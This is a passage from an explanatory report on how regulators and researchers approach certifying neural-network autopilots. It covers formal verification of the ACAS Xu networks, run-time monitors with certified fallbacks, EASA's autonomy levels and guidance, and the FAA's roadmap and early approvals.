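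Introducing the same drift into a learned and a rule-based autopilot would test whether pilots supervise the learned one less well, but not whether its own errors are harder to recognise. To test that, researchers would have to search for inputs that make the network fail by itself, and check whether crews notice those failures as quickly as they notice the rule-based autopilot's.

Merlin's next phase on the C-130J includes human factors evaluations and tests of how the system behaves during failures. If Merlin or the US military publishes response times, they could be the first for a system of this kind. But if the flight controls are conventional, the results will be more informative about misheard instructions than about a neural network flying the aircraft.

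## Proofs, safety monitors and certification for learned systems

An airline cannot use a learned autopilot until a regulator approves it. For ordinary flight software, approval rests largely on documents that link what the aircraft must do to individual lines of code. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's trained weights to requirements in this way, so they have looked for other evidence, mainly mathematical proofs and separate systems that check the network in flight.

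### Where the paper trail stops

In the altitude-hold law, for example, a written requirement sets the gain at 0.02 degrees per foot, one line of code applies it, and a test checks that line. An inspector can ask why the line is there and have it removed if no requirement calls for it.

A neural network that holds altitude runs on ordinary code that multiplies numbers by weights and adds the results. Engineers can trace every line of that code to a requirement, but only to one such as "calculate this network correctly", which has nothing to do with altitude. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and engineers cannot link a weight's value, such as 0.37 rather than 0.41, to any requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) concludes that for learned systems "those links are broken".

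The usual measure of thorough testing, how much of the code the tests have run, also fails for neural networks. A conventional program with separate branches for climbing and descending needs at least two tests to cover both. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every neuron takes some part in every calculation.

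Engineers also list the ways each component can fail and work out the effects on the aircraft. The FAA warns that they may be unable to do this for a learned system, because its abnormal behaviour may be impossible to identify in advance.

### Proving a rule for every input

Much of the research on proofs uses one example, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) for uncrewed aircraft. It commands a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its designers calculated the best command for a huge number of situations and stored the answers in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced table needs more than 2 GB, whereas a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in about a thousandth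 of the space.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes 45 of these networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The system chooses a network based on the previous command (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height (nine options). One rule is that the networks should command a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

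Tests can check that rule only for the positions and speeds somebody tries. A proof can cover all positions and speeds at once because each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose a neuron receives a number x between 0 and 5 and outputs x − 2 or zero, whichever is larger. If x is 2 or less, the output is zero. If x is more than 2, the output is x − 2, which is at most 3. These two cases cover every x in the range, so the output never exceeds 3.

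Three hundred neurons, each either on or off, have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), too many for any computer to check one by one. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver that avoids most of this work. It starts with a solution in which some neurons break the on-or-off rule, repairs them as it goes, and splits the problem into separate cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten rules on the ACAS Xu networks and proved most of them, including the rule about an aircraft straight ahead. The solver could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

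Later researchers have extended the approach. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts it to convolutional networks, the type often used for camera images. But checking such a rule exactly is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Other tools handle larger networks by calculating approximate bounds, but they may be unable to decide whether a rule holds. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison that found no tool that both scales to large networks and settles every case.

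A network that only holds altitude could be small enough to verify with exact methods. Engineers might prove that for any altitude error up to 1,000 ft and any climb rate within a stated range, it never commands more than 10 degrees nose up or down. That would rule out some of the bad commands on unfamiliar inputs that worry critics, without testing 10²⁰ combinations. A network that finds the runway in a camera image is much harder to verify because it usually has far more neurons, and nobody can write an exact formula for which arrangements of pixels show a runway.

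For simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead run the network on every entry in the original table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the computer checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no match. The best networks were right on at least 97% of entries, so the exceptions were few enough for the whole system to fit in current avionics.

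The combined system is then correct at every point in the table, but the guarantee does not directly apply when an aircraft's distance or angle falls between two points. The method also needs a table of right answers, which nobody has for a network trained on a captain's flying. Engineers trained the network because they could not write down what to do in every situation.

### A correct network can still lead to a collision

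A rule about individual commands does not cover what happens over a whole encounter. For as long as another aircraft is straight ahead, a network could alternate every second between commanding a strong left turn and a strong right turn. It would obey the rule because it always commands a turn, but its aircraft would weave by 3 degrees and fly into the other one.

Bak and Tran checked the ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They started from every near-collision state, with the two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 ft apart horizontally, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the aircraft could have reached it from a safe distance. To make the problem as easy as possible for the system, they assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed.

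The networks still allowed collisions. Bak and Tran proved that a modified version, in which the computer rounds its measurements before using them, was safe, but only under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. Because the original networks allowed collisions, a manufacturer's proof about a learned autopilot should include the aircraft's response, and preferably wind, sensor errors and delays. The collision finding concerns an early prototype and does not mean that the collision-avoidance systems now entering service are unsafe.

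Pilots are much harder to include in a proof. An engineer can prove that a command stays below 10 degrees, but no formula can predict whether a tired crew will notice that a 6-degree command is wrong. A proof about the network also does not show that the network's inputs are correct. On Qantas 72, the flight control computers followed their logic correctly after accepting false angle-of-attack data.

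### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can limit the harm from a network's errors without proving that it always behaves well. A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler system that checks the aircraft's state during flight. If the aircraft nears a safety limit, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and switches to a hand-written fallback that engineers can certify in the usual way.

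Suppose a learned autopilot must not go below 1,000 ft. The fallback takes one second to take control, then pulls up with an extra quarter of a g, or about 8 ft/s². An aircraft descending at v feet per second loses v feet during the delay and v²/16 feet while levelling off.

| Descent rate | Lost in the delay | Lost while levelling off | Lowest safe height to switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) | 25 ft | 39 ft | 1,064 ft |
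| 3,000 ft/min (50 ft/s) | 50 ft | 156 ft | 1,206 ft |
| 6,000 ft/min (100 ft/s) | 100 ft | 625 ft | 1,725 ft |

At the highest rate, switching one second late takes the aircraft 100 ft below the limit. Always switching at 1,725 ft would be safe at all three rates but would interrupt every ordinary descent to 1,500 ft. The monitor therefore has to recalculate the switching height as the descent rate changes.

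Sensor noise can also cause needless switches. If the monitor checks the aircraft ten times a second and one check in a million gives a false alarm, it will switch needlessly about once every 28 hours. An airline whose fleet flies 1,000 hours a day would have about 36 such switches a day. Requiring three bad readings in a row would prevent most of them, but it would delay a needed switch by 0.2 seconds, during which the aircraft would lose 20 ft at the highest descent rate. Each needless switch replaces a working autopilot with one that may not follow the route, and gives the crew a reason to distrust the system.

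The FAA lists several open research questions about these monitors. One is why the fallback should not fly the aircraft all the time if it is guaranteed to be safe. In the example, the fallback can only level off. A fallback that could complete the flight would remove much of the reason for using a network.

A monitor like this would make a learned autopilot easier to supervise above the altitude limit. If the aircraft cannot go below 1,000 ft, the crew has time to work out why it is descending. The crew does not have that time during landing, when the aircraft has to go below the limit and a slow response is most dangerous.

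A monitor catches only the errors it checks for. If the learned autopilot turns to the wrong heading at a safe height, the pilots still have to notice the error. Bad data can also make the monitor fail, as seems to have happened on Sriwijaya 182, where a false spoiler signal kept a monitor from disengaging the autothrottle. Every switch to the fallback is a mode change the crew did not ask for, so it needs a clear alert, and pilots need to know beforehand how the fallback behaves.

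### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, in service since 2014, is a rule-based safety monitor, and the controller it monitors is usually the human pilot. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its standard 5 g recovery at that moment, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control.

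Because the system waits until the last moment to act, pilots can fly low on purpose without setting it off. They can also override it. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots might switch off a system they disliked, and it couldn't prevent collisions while off.

The pilots it has saved are the best evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service, but the system deals with only one danger and has one recovery manoeuvre. It would not transfer directly to an airliner. An F-16 pulling 5 g has 4 g left to curve its path upwards after supporting its own weight, while an airliner limited to 2.5 g has 1.5 g. At the same rate of descent, the airliner needs about 2.7 times as much height to level off. Its system would therefore have to act earlier, when it is more likely that the pilot would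 still recover unaided.

Researchers are applying the idea to learned systems. He and Schumann, at NASA's Ames Research Center, combined a run-time monitor with a camera-based network that guides an uncrewed aircraft along the middle of a runway. Checking whether the aircraft has left the runway is simple, but the monitor needs position data that does not come from the same network.

### EASA's levels and the pilot's power to override

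European regulators classify AI systems by how they share authority with people. EASA (2026) described four levels to a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest draft guidance, explains how the levels are subdivided.

| Level | What the AI does | What people can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Processes information in the background | Nothing to override |
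| 1A and 1B | Informs a person or helps with a choice | The person decides |
| 2A and 2B | Decides and acts | Override it at any moment |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Step in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nobody is involved |

A learned autopilot supervised by two pilots would presumably be at Level 2. But the levels describe who has authority, which is only part of controllability. The crew of Turkish 1951, for example, could have overridden the autothrottle at any moment.

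In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

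In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind some learned flight controllers. Earlier guidance concentrated on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The draft is not binding either, but aircraft makers can use it to see what the agency is likely to ask for.

EASA wants a "clear and workable human role" that includes training, alerts, override and recovery. It says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is a sensible question, because many crews had a working disconnect button and did not use it in time. But it is less precise than the tests for conventional autopilots, in which a pilot waits one or three seconds after recognising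 a failure before recovering.

For Level 3, the blog post describes two replacements for a pilot who watches throughout. In remote oversight, a person elsewhere responds to alerts. In delegated oversight, a separate automatic system watches instead, much like a run-time monitor. A remote overseer would lose most chances to notice an error that set off no alert, and would have to understand the situation from scratch. Bainbridge made the same objection to alarms in 1983. With delegated oversight, the flight's safety doesn't depend on human override, so the evidence for the monitor would have to be much stronger.

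The draft distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those a pilot needs during a flight. The pilot should get the right information at the right time and level of detail, not a full account of the network. Experimental evidence supports this, since Army aviators did worse when their display showed the automation's reasoning.

The draft also uses a system's operational domain, the conditions it was designed and trained for, as a partial substitute for tracing behaviour to requirements. Engineers may be unable to say which rule produced a command, but they can check whether the aircraft was in conditions the system was approved for. A cockpit warning that the aircraft was about to leave those conditions could also help pilots.

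One idea in the draft could speed up approvals by lowering the required level of assurance one step for a manufacturer that shows its AI makes flying safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic. The exception is sensible because service experience cannot show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Regulators generally want them to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about three billion hours without one.

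### Flying with fewer pilots

EASA has also studied whether airlines could safely leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests, or fly with a single pilot throughout. In 2025 it concluded that nobody could yet show that cruising with one pilot at the controls, in today's cockpits, would be as safe as having two. Its concerns included the pilot at the controls falling ill or asleep, the other pilot being groggy when woken, and the loss of cross-checking.

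The study's conclusion matters for learned autopilots, although it did not examine them. A second pilot often notices what the first has missed, so replacing that pilot with AI would also remove one of the people who supervise it. Even with two co-pilots awake while the captain rested, the crew of Air France 447 could not recover the aircraft.

### The FAA starts with low-risk uses

The FAA has issued less general guidance than EASA and prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the American approach "applications first" and the European one "standards first". Both regulators currently want models that stop learning before they enter service. The FAA distinguishes this "learned AI" from "learning AI", which keeps changing in flight, and treats learning AI as a subject for research. The F-18 whose adaptive software went wrong within about two seconds is a good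 reason to start with models that don't change in flight.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA estimated that regulators might agree on ways to assure the most critical learned systems in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It also said that problems between people and automation should be handled as ordinary human-factors problems unless AI adds a new risk. Ordinary human-factors methods would be adequate for a missing alert or a badly placed button, but engineers need evidence about the model as well as the cockpit when a network behaves unpredictably outside its training data.

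A research report that the FAA published in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, puts more emphasis on what is missing. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. These recommendations conflict less than they may seem to with the roadmap's expectation that existing regulations will be adequate for learned systems. A regulation can still require that equipment does its job without creating an unacceptable hazard, while engineers develop new ways to show that a network meets that requirement. The research behind the report ended in September 2024, so it does not reflect the last two years of progress in AI.

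*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a second report for the FAA, examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a conventional autopilot does the steering. "DAL A" is the highest of five design assurance levels, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

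Paul and colleagues' safety argument has three parts: the requirements describe what people actually need, the system meets them, and nothing else it does causes unacceptable harm. The last part is the hardest for a network, because engineers cannot list everything it might do. They consider one version of the system that a pilot can override and another with no human involved.

The first version would be safer only if the pilot had time to act. At 130 knots, an aircraft whose path is 3 degrees off the runway's direction drifts sideways at about 11.5 ft/s. If it starts in the middle of a runway 150 ft wide, its centre reaches the edge in about 6.5 seconds, and its outer wheels reach it sooner. A manufacturer that counts on the pilot to correct the network should have to demonstrate a recovery within that time, with pilots who do not know the error is coming.

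### What regulators have approved so far

By December 2026, no civil regulator appears to have certified a neural network to move the flight controls of an airliner. The clearest progress is on a minor function, a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA assigned it assurance level D, the second lowest, and agreed with Collins on the evidence needed to approve it. They also expected EASA to approve its first AI systems by the end of 2025.

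EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B, where a failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. That would probably exclude a learned autopilot that lands an airliner. An international standard that both regulators could use was due in mid-2026, but its first edition covers only levels C and D. In August, Christensen and colleagues still described a standard from the same working group as forthcoming.

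Regulators have meanwhile approved systems that do more of the flying but are not described as learned. Embraer's Phenom 300EV business jet has American, European and Brazilian certification with a Garmin system that can land the aircraft if the pilot cannot, according to AVweb's *Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification*. A passenger can start the system, or it can start automatically. AVweb's *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* reports that Brazil has also certified a system that controls an Embraer E195-E2 airliner's pitch and bank during take-off and the initial climb, while the pilots still keep the aircraft straight on the runway.

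Learned agents have flown the X-62A, but it is an experimental military aircraft and test pilots were aboard. Merlin is still seeking its first civil approval. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* predicts that manufacturers will begin with narrow functions that engineers can check thoroughly. For an autopilot, that could mean a learned altitude hold for cruise, with a proven limit on its commands and a conventional altitude hold as the fallback.
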